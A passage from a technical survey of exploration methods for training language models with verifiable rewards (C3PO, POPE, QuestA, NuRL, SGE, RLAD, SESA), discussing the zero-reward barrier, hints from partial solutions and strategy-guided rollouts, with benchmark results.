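Its solutions varied in approach as well as wording. A classifier trained to judge whether two solutions take the same approach found about 50% more distinct groups among them than among DAPO's. But too strong a bonus produced useless variety. With $\lambda = 2$, the explorer averaged 23.6 different final answers per AIME problem, compared with 8.9 for the base model. The student trained on its output averaged only 7.9, and student accuracy was highest near $\lambda = 0.5$.

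The filter and the final reinforcement learning stage both matter. On AIME 2024, the full procedure reached 52.8%, while leaving out either one gave about 49.8%, slightly below DAPO's 50.1%. Replacing the prediction-error bonus with a version of the hidden-state bonus lowered the average over five benchmarks by less than one point. The paper's tables include no explorer trained without a bonus, so some of the gain could come from imitating short, correct answers, whether or not novelty helped find them.

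The procedure requires storing and managing at least two models, as well as running the supervised stage. Training explorers in parallel saves time but not computing power. The explorer receives its bonus only for correct answers, so it gets no more guidance than DAPO provides on a problem it never solves.

### When another policy writes the rollouts

Learning from an explorer creates a mismatch, because the policy gradient assumes that the policy being updated wrote the rollouts. If an explorer uses a method half the time and the policy uses it 1% of the time, the explorer's rollouts give a misleading picture of how the policy performs. The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each rollout's update by how likely it was under the policy $\pi$ compared with the explorer $\mu$:

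$$w(y) = \prod_t \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In this example, if the two models carry out the method identically, each rollout that uses it has a weight of 0.02. The explorer uses the method in about 50 of every 100 rollouts, and together those 50 count as much as the one the policy would have produced itself. An exact correction therefore makes learning from a rare method steadier, but no faster on average.

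The correction also varies widely for long answers because the ratio is a product over all tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the policy than under the explorer, the weight is about 21,000, and if each is 1% less likely, it is about 0.00004. Developers limit extreme weights or discard the rollouts that have them, which makes training more stable but means the correction is no longer exactly right on average.

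Punjwani and Goldblum avoid the ratio by using supervised fine-tuning. The student imitates the explorer's correct answers at full weight, even those it would have been unlikely to write itself. Worked solutions have this advantage over sampled rewards. But the student also copies any flaws in those answers, so the filter is very important.

### Exploring by changing the parameters

Another way to get different rollouts is to add a little noise to the model's parameters before generation. Unlike temperature, this noise can change which token ranks first. It also stays the same for a whole rollout, so the model deviates consistently from beginning to end. This resembles Thompson sampling, except that each draw is a whole model instead of a set of win rates.

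Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, learn how much noise to add to each parameter. Their optimizer keeps an average value $m$ and a spread $\sigma$ for every parameter, and draws a model by

$$\hat\theta = m + \sigma \odot z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The best of their three methods, C3PO, draws four such models for each batch. Each writes four rollouts per problem, and the method computes advantages over all 16 together. If one variant solves a problem and the others fail, the group contains a useful contrast.

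C3PO has the mismatch described above because four noisy models generate the rollouts for one update. The researchers use importance sampling over whole answers and mask out answers with extreme ratios, which they found important for stable training. Storing and replaying the noise instead would have taken more memory.

Training with C3PO instead of GRPO raised average accuracy per try over six mathematics benchmarks from 43.0% to 44.0% for OLMo 3 7B and from 45.4% to 46.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The largest gains, up to 5.8 points, were on AIME, but scores on those small tests have standard errors of about three points. On a programming benchmark, OLMo 3 improved from 13.8% to 15.2%.

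The researchers also measured exploration during training. For each method, they counted the problems where it found at least one correct rollout and GRPO found none, then subtracted the problems where the reverse happened. C3PO led GRPO on this measure throughout training. A method that raised the temperature when entropy fell trailed GRPO and often produced text with no usable answer. Because the models in two runs diverge during training, later gains on this measure may partly reflect a better policy rather than a wider search, but C3PO's early lead is harder to explain that way.

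C3PO doesn't explicitly measure how much answers differ. It relies on different parameters to produce usefully different text, but a noisy model may just reword its usual solution or make more mistakes. The amount of noise needs careful tuning. When the researchers reduced the setting that limits the noise by a factor of ten, accuracy fell to zero. Replacing the learned noise with equal noise for every parameter made C3PO perform worse than GRPO.

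C3PO does about as much arithmetic as GRPO but takes about 1.5 times as long, because the software has to load each new set of parameters and generate smaller batches. Venkatkrishna and colleagues report only accuracy per try for the finished models, so their benchmark results don't show whether this kind of exploration also lets a model solve more problems when it gets many tries.

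## Getting a first success on problems the model never solves

A wider search helps only once a rollout succeeds, because ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal when every rollout in a group fails. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, call this the zero-reward barrier. It can keep a model from learning from a large part of its training data. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, solved fewer than half of the problems in a common mathematics training set with 32 tries at each. To save computing power, many training runs discard problems that the model never solves.

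### Four methods that stayed at zero

Prakash and Buvanesh studied the barrier with a graph-search task that needs almost no outside knowledge. The model reads a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph and has to write out the path from the centre to the end of one branch. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved the hard version, which has ten branches of ten nodes each.

None of the four training methods they tried solved the full version either. The first was GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The second, VinePPO, gives each step of an answer its own advantage by sampling completions from just before and just after the step and comparing how often they succeed. The third, "progress rewards", does the same but uses a different model, the prover, to write the completions. The last trains the model to succeed at least once in several tries, much like pass@k training. All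 four could solve a small version with three branches of three nodes, where the base model's success rate started at about 20%, so faulty code is unlikely to explain the failures.

VinePPO gives a step a non-zero advantage only if the step changes the success rate of the completions. Here that rate was 0 before and after every step, so the model got no extra reward. A capable prover should avoid this, so Prakash and Buvanesh tried two, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. At least half of the steps then had a non-zero advantage, but the model's answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters, perhaps because the provers reasoned too differently from the model. The fourth method put such large negative weights on failures that the model's answers broke down too. A stronger KL penalty stopped the breakdown but produced no successes.

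Changing the training problems so that half were graphs with five branches of five nodes let the model learn to solve the hard graphs as well, with the plain algorithm and a reward only for the final path.

Other easy graphs did not help. On graphs with two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. On graphs with branches of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list without backtracking. Both times it solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. But mixing all four kinds of graph in equal parts worked, so a developer doesn't need to know in advance which easy problems will help.

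Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the model learned skills from the useful graphs, such as following a branch to its end and returning to the centre, and could then search among skills instead of tokens. One of their provers, trained only on the graphs with five branches of five nodes, solved about 65% of the hard ones, which supports this explanation. The same procedure works for graphs of every size, which makes transfer between them unusually easy. In a blog post about the study, Prakash and Buvanesh add that fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful answers also helped.

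Partial credit can get training started if calculating it doesn't require a complete success. For example, scoring a program by the share of tests it passes can separate a nearly working program from a useless one. Berkeley RDI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, studied programming puzzles adapted from the Flash game Manufactoria, including some on which GPT-5 had a success rate of zero. It concluded that reinforcement learning can discover something new, "but only when trained wisely". *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) describes this work as showing that models can learn problems they initially never solve if the reward is fine-grained enough.

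### The Matthew effect

A rising average score can hide a lack of progress on the hardest problems. *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (Noukhovitch, 2026) breaks down the average by difficulty for a mathematics training run on Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, tested on the 30 questions of AIME 2025. Noukhovitch labelled a question hard if the starting model failed it 32 times, and divided the rest evenly into medium and easy. The starting model solved 3.8% of the medium questions and 22.7% of the easy ones per try.

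Most of the improvement came from the easy questions, while most questions with no success in 32 tries still had none at the end. This is another case of the Matthew effect, which Noukhovitch tentatively links to primacy bias. The run did not train on these questions, so the result shows that skills learned on other problems mostly did not carry over to the hardest ones. There were only 30 questions, so each group is small.

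*Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an earlier version of *POPE*, describes a run in which the share of training problems unsolved in 16 tries first fell and then rose. After step 150, the model failed some problems that the base model could solve, while the share it solved every time kept growing.

Noukhovitch's method for these hard problems, Never Give Up, has been applied to mathematics and code. It includes techniques for asynchronous training, in which some machines generate rollouts while others update the model. A rollout can then be stale, meaning an older version of the model generated it.

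Staleness matters for any method that reuses rare successes. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, it needs about 690 rollouts for an even chance of one success. At eight rollouts per visit, that is 87 visits, so it makes sense to store a success for reuse. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) describes methods that insert a stored success into a group whose new rollouts all failed. Many of them treat the old rollout as if the current policy had generated it, which biases the update. Importance sampling can correct for the change of policy, but the group's average then mixes rollouts from different policies, so the normalised advantages don't correspond to any single policy. Replay also can't help with a problem the model has never solved, because there is no success to store.

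Hard problems often go abruptly from unsolved to solved, so the time to the first success matters. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) introduces NAPO, a method that learns from failed rollouts. It found first successes earlier than GRPO with the same number of rollouts. But failures teach the model only what to avoid, and a hard problem still leaves a vast number of other wrong answers to try.

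### Starting partway through a solution

Another approach is to include part of the solution in the prompt. Suppose a solution has two halves, and the model writes each correctly with probability 0.001. Starting from the beginning, it succeeds once in a million tries. If the prompt supplies the first half, it succeeds once in a thousand. *QuestA* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this result, in which a good hint reduces the number of samples needed to roughly its square root.

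To find hard problems, one study gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model eight tries at each of 220,000 problems and kept the 26,000 that it solved at most once. During training, each prompt included the first half of a solution, taken from DeepSeek-R1's final write-up without the long reasoning before it. The tests included no hints. The study's best model of this size scored 59.5% on AIME 2025, a gain of 10 points.

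The paper also lists the 2024 and 2025 AIME questions that two models failed in all 32 tries, before and after training. The two starting models had 29 such failures between them, and the trained versions had 23. Every question that a trained version never solved had also gone unsolved by its starting model. If the drop were due to chance alone, some questions would probably have gone from solved at least once to never solved. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the hints from that of additional training.

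The model can also write its own hints. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents NuRL, a method in which the model sees a problem with its correct answer, explains why the answer is right, and condenses the explanation into a general hint about the knowledge required. Training uses the hint only if every rollout on the problem fails. The model then generates a new group of rollouts, all but one with the hint. Leaving one without it makes it less likely that all the rollouts succeed, which would give no signal, just as when they all fail.

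With these hints, average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from GRPO's 35.9% to 37.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, and from 79.3% to 80.1% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Hints from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, raised the averages to 39.3% and 80.7%. These gains are small, but NuRL also raised pass@1024, which GRPO left at the base model's level. Results got worse as hints revealed more about the answer, and giving the answer itself hurt performance. A model that knows the answer can write reasoning that leads to it without solving the problem.

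The borrowed text can even come from a weaker model. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B continue solutions begun by two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Qwen's predictions were less certain when it continued another model's text than when it continued its own, but after a few sentences it adapted and its entropy dropped. They cut each borrowed opening just before the largest drop and used the openings for 20% of the training prompts.

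The openings sometimes misled the model and lowered its average reward during training. They also reduced the number of groups in which every rollout had the same score. On six mathematics benchmarks, the method generally outperformed GRPO, and the gap grew as $k$ increased. The training set was ordinary competition mathematics, much of which the model could already solve, so these results are better evidence that the method widens the search than that it produces first successes on unsolved problems.

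### Guided and unguided versions of the same problem

Qu and colleagues tested guided starts on harder problems, which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times with up to 32,000 tokens per try. Their method, POPE, gives the model the opening of a solution written by a person or another trusted source. For each problem, they tried openings of several lengths and kept the shortest that led the base model to at least one success. If none did, they used an opening of random length, less than a quarter of the solution. They prompted the model to study the partial solution and continue from it.

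The training set contains each problem twice, once with the opening and once without. In both cases the model learns only from text it wrote, so the update never trains it to reproduce the human solution.

Learning to finish other people's solutions also helps the model solve the problem without guidance. Qu and colleagues explain that guided rollouts teach the model to succeed from certain intermediate points, so without guidance it only has to reach one of them. When it does, the success also reinforces the steps that led there. Reasoning models can reach these points more easily because they restate and recheck earlier steps. A guided rollout often works through the hint again in the model's own words, and an unguided rollout could plausibly produce similar text.

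Overlapping text may explain the transfer from guided to unguided problems. In a test of this explanation, the instruction was changed so that the model had to continue from the partial solution without repeating, rephrasing or mentioning it. The model then did better on guided problems and worse on unguided ones, as the explanation predicts. The new instruction may also have changed the model's reasoning in other ways, so the test doesn't prove that the overlap causes the transfer.

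The table gives results without guidance. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Fine-tuning on full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
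| Hard problems, POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy problems | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard and 256 easy problems, POPE | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems, POPE | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

Fine-tuning on the full solutions made the model worse on both competitions, probably because people write solutions very differently from the way the model reasons. The solutions did help when the model used them as a starting point for its own attempts.

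Ordinary reinforcement learning also made considerable progress on the hard problems, so POPE sped up a search that sometimes succeeded without it. The base model solved these problems in 0.6% of tries, and a problem with that success rate has about a 48% chance of going unsolved in 128 tries.

### What did not help on hard problems

Qu and colleagues also tried the usual methods for broadening exploration on the hard problems. Training with an entropy bonus and a KL penalty solved about as many problems as plain training, but token entropy rose out of control early in the run and never recovered. A looser upper clip had much the same effect. They argue that a single update on a rare success takes probability away from the model's usual tokens without properly teaching it the new solution, which makes its predictions less certain overall. The results varied a great deal with the clipping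 threshold, so a better-tuned threshold might do less damage. Pass@k training solved fewer problems as $k$ increased.

Adding easy problems also hurt performance on the hard ones. When Qu and colleagues mixed in 256 problems that the base model solved about 30% of the time, pass@16 on the hard problems fell from 32.9% to 23.8%. With 1,000 easy problems, accuracy per try on the hard ones was only 2.2%. They attribute this to ray interference, the tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving where it already earns reward. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so frequent updates from easy problems can undo progress on hard ones. Guidance prevented most of the loss because the model then also earned rewards on the hard problems from early in training.

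In a smaller experiment, the model trained on one hard problem and one easy one. When the easy problem was unrelated, the model learned the hard one much more slowly than when it trained on the hard problem alone. An easy problem with the same initial success rate, but worded similarly to the hard one, slowed learning less or not at all. *POPE* is inconsistent about this second case, describing it as slightly faster than training on the hard problem alone in one place and slower in another.

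### Why easy problems helped in one study and hurt in another

Adding easy graphs made training on hard graphs work, whereas adding easy mathematics problems hindered training on hard ones. The most likely reason is that the easy and hard graphs have more in common than the easy and hard mathematics problems do. The same procedure solves every graph, so practice on small graphs also prepares the model for large ones. Two competition problems may share little beyond general habits such as checking one's work, which Qwen3-4B-Instruct already had. The experiment with two problems supports this explanation, since the related problem interfered less.

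The starting points also differed, because the model occasionally solved the hard mathematics problems, whereas training on the hard graphs alone achieved nothing. Adding easy graphs therefore could not worsen the result, but adding easy mathematics problems could reduce the influence of those occasional successes on training.

Transfer also failed in the graph study when the training graphs were too easy. The model learned a shortcut and made no progress on the hard graphs. Together, the two studies suggest that a curriculum, a planned progression from easy to hard problems, works when the easy problems require the same method as the hard ones. Nobody has yet tested this directly by varying the similarity of a large set of problems while holding their difficulty fixed. Prakash and Buvanesh's advice to include every available easy problem makes sense for easier versions of one task, but Qu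 and colleagues' results are evidence against it for a broad collection of math problems.

### Problems without a known solution

The methods differ in what a developer must have before training starts. Checking a mathematics answer automatically usually requires the correct answer, but not a derivation of it.

| Method | What it adds to training | What it requires besides a checker |
|---|---|---|
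| Easier problems | Versions the model sometimes solves | Easier problems that use the same method |
| NAPO | Updates from failed rollouts | Nothing |
| Prefixes from weaker models | The opening of another model's attempt | A second, smaller model |
| NuRL | A general hint | The correct final answer |
| QuestA | The first half of a solution | A worked solution |
| POPE | The shortest opening that works | A worked solution |

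QuestA and POPE can therefore teach a model to solve problems that a person or a stronger model has already solved, but they can't guide it on an open problem. NuRL needs less, but it still can't produce a hint for a problem without a known answer.

Methods that use known solutions could still help indirectly, if skills learned on solved problems carry over to unsolved ones. POPE's gains on HMMT are a modest sign that they do. In Yang's experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, however, neither hints nor full derivations measurably improved results on other problems. For an open problem with a reliable checker, such as finding a formal proof or writing a faster program, developers can use easier versions, partial credit, failed attempts and text from other models. The evidence that these can raise a success rate from zero comes mainly from artificial puzzles.

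### When a success is not enough

Even a first success may not lead to learning. Chen, He and Zhao trained three small models with GRPO and followed the problems that each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model sampled at least one correct answer during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. To reduce noise, they counted only problems that met this definition in three separate runs.

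| Model | No success sampled | Learned | Unlearnable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24% | 26% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38% | 32% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47% | 14% | 17% |

The shares don't add up to 100% because some problems changed category between runs.

A shortage of successes was not the main cause of the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems. The gap remained when the researchers ensured that every group of eight rollouts contained exactly one correct one, replaying stored correct rollouts where necessary. It also remained with groups of 64 rollouts, after fine-tuning on correct answers from another model, with a looser upper clipping bound, and without the KL penalty. Training on similar problems and on subproblems written by GPT-5 helped little.

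Correct answers to unlearnable problems often relied on bad reasoning. In one example, the model had to find the volume of a region in space. It treated the region as a flat square with an area of 256, multiplied by 1/8 without justification, and got the correct answer, 32. Reinforcing such an answer teaches the model nothing it can use again. Chen, He and Zhao also compared the updates that correct answers to different problems would produce. Updates from unlearnable problems pointed in unusual directions, so training on the other problems did little to help the model solve them. In two models that had received 20 billion tokens of additional training before reinforcement learning, the updates from hard problems were more similar to the rest, which suggests that the remedy may lie in that earlier stage.

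The size of the effect is uncertain. A problem with a true success rate of 15% has about a 27% chance of scoring below 10% in a test of 32 samples. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) repeated the classification with five runs and counted 145 to 150 unlearnable problems in each. The original rule for combining the runs gave 74, and another rule gave 228. Sampling the same model again reproduced much of the disagreement between runs.

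They found a similar weakness in the comparison of updates. Hard problems have fewer correct rollouts, so estimates of their updates are noisier and look less alike. In the original comparison, updates from easy problems were 2.3 times as similar as those from unlearnable ones. With equal numbers of correct rollouts, the ratio fell to 1.5, so noise explains much of the difference but not all.

In Yang's experiment, by contrast, the model usually learned from its successes, though only on the same problem. When it solved a training problem in one to six of eight tries, its success rate on that problem was 16 to 18 percentage points higher the next time it came up.

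## Exploring among strategies written in words

Hints from known solutions change where a rollout starts, but they exist only for problems that someone has solved. A model can also guide itself by writing a short plan before it acts. The plan is a higher-level action because it determines many later tokens, so developers can seek variety among plans instead of among tokens. In the example with six decisions and a thousand routine tokens, they would mainly vary the decisions.

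### Strategy-Guided Exploration

Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, apply this idea to agents, which take a series of actions in an environment such as a phone. Their method, developed at Apple, is called SGE. At each step the model sees an observation $o$, then writes a strategy $s$, further reasoning $y$ and an action $a$, with probability

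$$p(s, y, a \mid o) = S_\pi(s \mid o)\;\pi(y \mid s, o)\;\pi(a \mid y, s, o)$$

Asking the model for a strategy first makes little difference by itself, since GRPO with such a prompt performed only slightly better than GRPO without it. SGE therefore changes only how the model samples the strategy, $S_\pi$.

One change is mixed-temperature sampling. In three of the four environments, the model writes the strategy at a temperature of 1.2 and everything else at 0.7. In one phone task, the agent has to open a menu to change a file's extension. In sixteen ordinary samples at this step, the agent tapped slightly different points on the file name. With SGE, the taps spread over several parts of the dialogue box, and one opened the menu.

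The other change is strategy reflection. SGE stores recent strategies with their outcomes. With a probability of 0.25, it shows the model a strategy that failed on the same task and prompts it to write a better one. In coding, the prompt can include the failed tests. SGE also shows successful strategies as inspiration, though less often in most environments. In one coding problem, two people can move only rightwards to taller buildings, and the program has to find the first building where they can meet. The failed strategy searched only to the right of both people, so it missed cases where one of them is already at the meeting place. According to Szot and colleagues, the model found this error during reflection and wrote a strategy that fixed it.

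### Training tasks and unseen tasks

The researchers trained a separate model of 3 to 8 billion parameters for each environment and rewarded it only for complete success. The table gives success rates per try on tasks outside the training set.

| Environment | What the agent does | Base model | GRPO | SGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Writes a Python program and can correct it once | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
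| AndroidWorld | Operates phone apps from screenshots | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Language Rearrangement | Moves objects around a simulated home | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| AppWorld | Calls functions in simulated apps | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

On the training tasks, SGE also beat a token-entropy bonus in every environment. In coding, it beat a prediction-error bonus and a version of RLAD, an earlier method that also uses written strategies.

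The coding results on training problems are the best evidence that SGE widens the search. The base model solved 69% of the 606 problems at least once in 2,048 tries. SGE reached a success rate of 73% per try, compared with 64% for the best baseline. A model with a 73% success rate must be able to solve at least 73% of the problems, so SGE learned to solve at least about 24 problems that the base model had failed on all 2,048 tries.

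Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the base model's pass@k no longer rose when the number of tries doubled. GRPO also had a similar chance to get lucky, with about 1,700 rollouts per problem over 1,000 updates, but it stayed below the base model's ceiling. However, the base model's tries were independent, while SGE could use the failed tests from earlier rollouts. The base model might have solved some of these problems too if it had received the same feedback over 2,048 tries.

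SGE also exceeded the base model's ceiling in Language Rearrangement. In AndroidWorld and AppWorld, its success rate per try stayed below the ceiling, but with enough tries it solved training tasks that the base model did not.

On unseen tasks, SGE beats GRPO by 7 to 17 points, which shows that what the model learned carries over to new tasks. Szot and colleagues report only success per try for these tasks, so the figures don't show whether SGE also increased the number of unseen tasks the model can solve at all. In coding, the drop from 73% on training problems to 29% on unseen ones suggests that much of the training success was specific to those problems, although the unseen ones may also be harder.

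The parts of SGE were tested by training Qwen3-8B on 144 coding problems that the smaller Qwen3-4B had failed 256 times each. Mixing two temperatures worked better than using either one for all tokens. Reflecting on successful strategies helped, and reflecting on failed ones helped more. The score of a model with 600 million parameters stayed near zero with or without SGE, so the method needs a model that can already plan. Mixing temperatures also lowered the untrained model's pass@1 and raised its pass@16, as a wider search usually does.

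### Who supplies the strategy

In SGE one model writes the strategy and carries it out. Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RLAD*, divide the work between two models. One writes "reasoning abstractions", short texts that describe a useful technique, a lemma or a common mistake, and the other solves the problem with their help. For a problem about sets of divisors of 2025, for example, an abstraction suggested writing each divisor as a list of its prime exponents. The reward for an abstraction $z$ on problem $x$ is the solver's average accuracy when it sees $z$:

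$$r(x, z) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{sol}}(\cdot \mid x, z)}\left[\mathrm{Acc}(y)\right]$$

The abstraction writer first learns from examples written by OpenAI's o4-mini. To stop the solver from ignoring the abstractions, some training prompts omit them, and every answer to those prompts gets zero reward. A KL penalty keeps the solver close to its original behaviour on those prompts, so it can earn more reward only by changing how it answers when it has an abstraction.

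SESA, which Kang and Zhang (2025), in *The Road Less Traveled*, introduced, uses a single model and no outside examples. The model writes several solution sketches in sequence and sees all the earlier ones each time, with instructions to make the next one different:

$$s_j \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{j-1}), \qquad y_j \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, s_j)$$

The model then expands each sketch $s_j$ into a full solution $y_j$ without seeing the others. Writing the sketches in sequence adds little delay because they are short, and the model can write the long solutions in parallel.

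An outside model can also name the strategy. In strategy nudging, from *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini suggests two techniques for each problem, such as "generating functions". Each rollout has an even chance of receiving one of them. If a method appears in one of every 1,000 ordinary rollouts but in half of those whose prompt names it, naming it cuts the expected number of rollouts needed to see it from 1,000 to two. The outside model doesn't have to be able to solve the problem. In a sample of 200 training problems, GPT-4o-mini failed about a third in all 16 tries.

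Nudging also changes the advantage. With $\bar r_z$ for the average reward of rollouts that received technique $z$ and $\bar r$ for the average of the whole group, the advantage before normalisation is

$$A_i = (r_i - \bar r_z) + \lambda(\bar r_z - \bar r)$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the same result as GRPO. Suppose one technique works in three of four rollouts and another in one of four. With $\lambda = 1.1$, a success with the reliable technique gets an advantage of +0.525 and a success with the unreliable one gets +0.475. A value of 0.9 reverses the order and favours the less reliable technique. Average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks was 59.8% with 1.1 and 55.6% with 0.9, although 0.9 would seem to be better for exploration. The prompts already supplied variety, so the update did better when it favoured the more reliable techniques.

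The strategy doesn't have to stay in words. Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, start from strategy texts by GPT-5.4 and convert each into the list of vectors that the model would read. Training then adjusts only these vectors, which come before every prompt, and leaves the model itself unchanged. To keep the tuned openings from becoming alike, the reward has a second term:

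$$R(x, y) + \beta \log q(z \mid x, y)$$

Here $R$ is the verifiable reward. A small classifier $q$ estimates which opening $z$ produced the answer $y$, and the bonus is higher when the estimate is right. On MATH500, the bonus raised Qwen3-4B-Base's pass@4 from 57.6% to 69.2%. This matched ordinary GRPO on the whole model, with a third or less of the training compute. Average accuracy was 50.5%, compared with 59.8% for ordinary GRPO. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the bonus added less than a percentage point to pass@4.

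Guided-RLVR, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided-RLVR*, chooses a single word at a time. A small controller network acts only at the end of a sentence, and only when the model is unusually uncertain about what comes next. It picks one of six classes of connective:

- reflection ("Wait")
- progression ("Then")
- causality ("Therefore", "Hence")
- causal reflection ("Since", "Because")
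- contrast ("But", "However")
- hypothesis ("If")

The method then raises the chosen word's probability from $p$ to one half by adding $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$ to its raw score, an increase of about 4.6 if $p$ is 0.01. The controller first learns from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning which class tends to follow a given sentence, then trains alongside the model on the same advantages.

| Method | Who supplies the strategy | What trains the supplier | What remains at test time |
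|---|---|---|---|
| SGE | The model itself | The reward for the task | The strategy prompt |
| RLAD | A second model | The solver's accuracy | Abstractions, optionally |
| SESA | The model itself, in sequence | No separate reward for sketches | Nothing |
| Strategy nudging | GPT-4o-mini | Nothing | Nothing |
| Tuned openings | Learned vectors | Correctness and distinctness | The vectors |
| Guided-RLVR | A controller network | The advantages of its rollouts | Nothing |

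### Whether the model follows its plan

A written strategy widens the search only if the rest of the answer depends on it. Qu and colleagues tested this on 200 pairs by asking o4-mini whether solutions followed a given abstraction. It judged that they did more often when the solver had seen that abstraction than when it had seen a different one or none. But RLAD's solver sometimes mentions the abstraction explicitly, and a judge could mistake that for actual use.

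Models don't automatically make good use of a strategy. Before RLAD training, abstractions lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, from 86.4% to 78.0%. After the training, abstractions raised the score from 87.3% to 88.4%.

One of the two tuned openings began as an instruction to write equations and solve them exactly, and the other as an instruction to split the problem into cases. After training, answers that used the first opening contained more equations and algebra, and answers that used the second contained more cases, subgoals and checks.

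Szot and colleagues don't measure how often SGE's actions match its strategies. In the phone example, different strategies led to taps on different parts of the screen, which suggests that the actions do match at least some of the time.

### Whether different plans have different effects

Two plans can differ in wording and still lead to the same solution. For example, Szot and colleagues print two strategies for one coding problem that both use binary search with a sliding window, although they present them as different approaches and describe the first as counting frequencies directly.

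The count of outcomes is better evidence because it ignores wording. It covers the different sets of tests that programs passed or failed on each coding problem during training, and SGE produced more of these outcomes than GRPO. Some of them may only reflect different bugs, but the programs did behave differently.

Other measures depend more on the text. In RLAD, solutions that followed different abstractions had less similar numerical representations than solutions that followed the same one, though such representations can also differ when only the wording changes. GPT-4o-mini judged that groups of eight rollouts more often contained additional approaches when strategy nudging named techniques in their prompts. Guided-RLVR raised the share of equations that appeared in only one of 128 answers from 13% to 16%. A connective such as "Because" doesn't specify a method, so this increase looks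 more like variety in how the model continues an argument than in its overall plan.

Kang and Zhang use the ratio of pass@16 to pass@1 as a sign of variety, which stayed higher with SESA than with ordinary sampling. This ratio is hard to interpret because it falls whenever pass@1 rises and pass@16 stays the same. SESA's largest gain was in the box-pushing game Sokoban, where it succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 16% for the best baseline. But in such games SESA varies the next action without writing a plan, so this result is better evidence for proposing options in sequence than for planning in words.

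A more practical test compares how many problems are solved with the same number of tries. On AIME 2025, sampling 16 solutions for each of 16 abstractions solved 71% of the problems at least once, while 256 solutions from a model trained with DAPO solved 65%. The two tuned openings also solved partly different sets of MATH500 problems, but chance explains part of that difference, since two samples from a single opening would also solve somewhat different sets.

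### Strategies the model rarely proposes

Searching over plans still depends on the base model, because the model has to sample the plan as text too. Raising the temperature makes rare options more likely, but very rare ones remain hard to sample. Suppose that at a key token in the plan, the model picks a rare option over the usual one once in 1,000 draws at a temperature of 0.7. At 1.2, it picks the rare option about once in 57 draws. If the original rate was one in a million, the new rate is still about one in 3,200.

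Showing the model what it has already tried can change these probabilities much more. Kang and Zhang demonstrated this with a task in which the model guesses places in China where treasure might be hidden. In 500 guesses, DeepSeek-V3.1 named only 11 different places when it gave one per reply, but 80 when it listed ten per reply.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was also trained to find 20 hidden locations. With ordinary DAPO training, it settled on one location, or 5% of the total, while with SESA it found 77%. Switching the collapsed model to SESA also restored some of its variety. The task involves no reasoning, so the result shows that a model can stop repeating itself but not that it can invent a method.

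SGE's reflection adds information about why a strategy failed, which may make the model likely to write a corrected strategy, even one it would almost never have written at first. That would explain why failed strategies helped more than successful ones.

Strategies from outside still have an advantage. Lee and colleagues compared three sources of techniques, using eight rollouts per problem and averaging the scores over four mathematics benchmarks.

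| Source of the technique | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 55.7% |
| The model being trained | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, random choice | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, the two most helpful of five | 55.2% |

The model's own suggestions probably repeat its existing habits. More surprisingly, the most helpful techniques gave the worst result. Lee and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than the quality of any single hint. However, each result seems to come from one training run, and three of the four benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so the ranking could change if the experiment were repeated.

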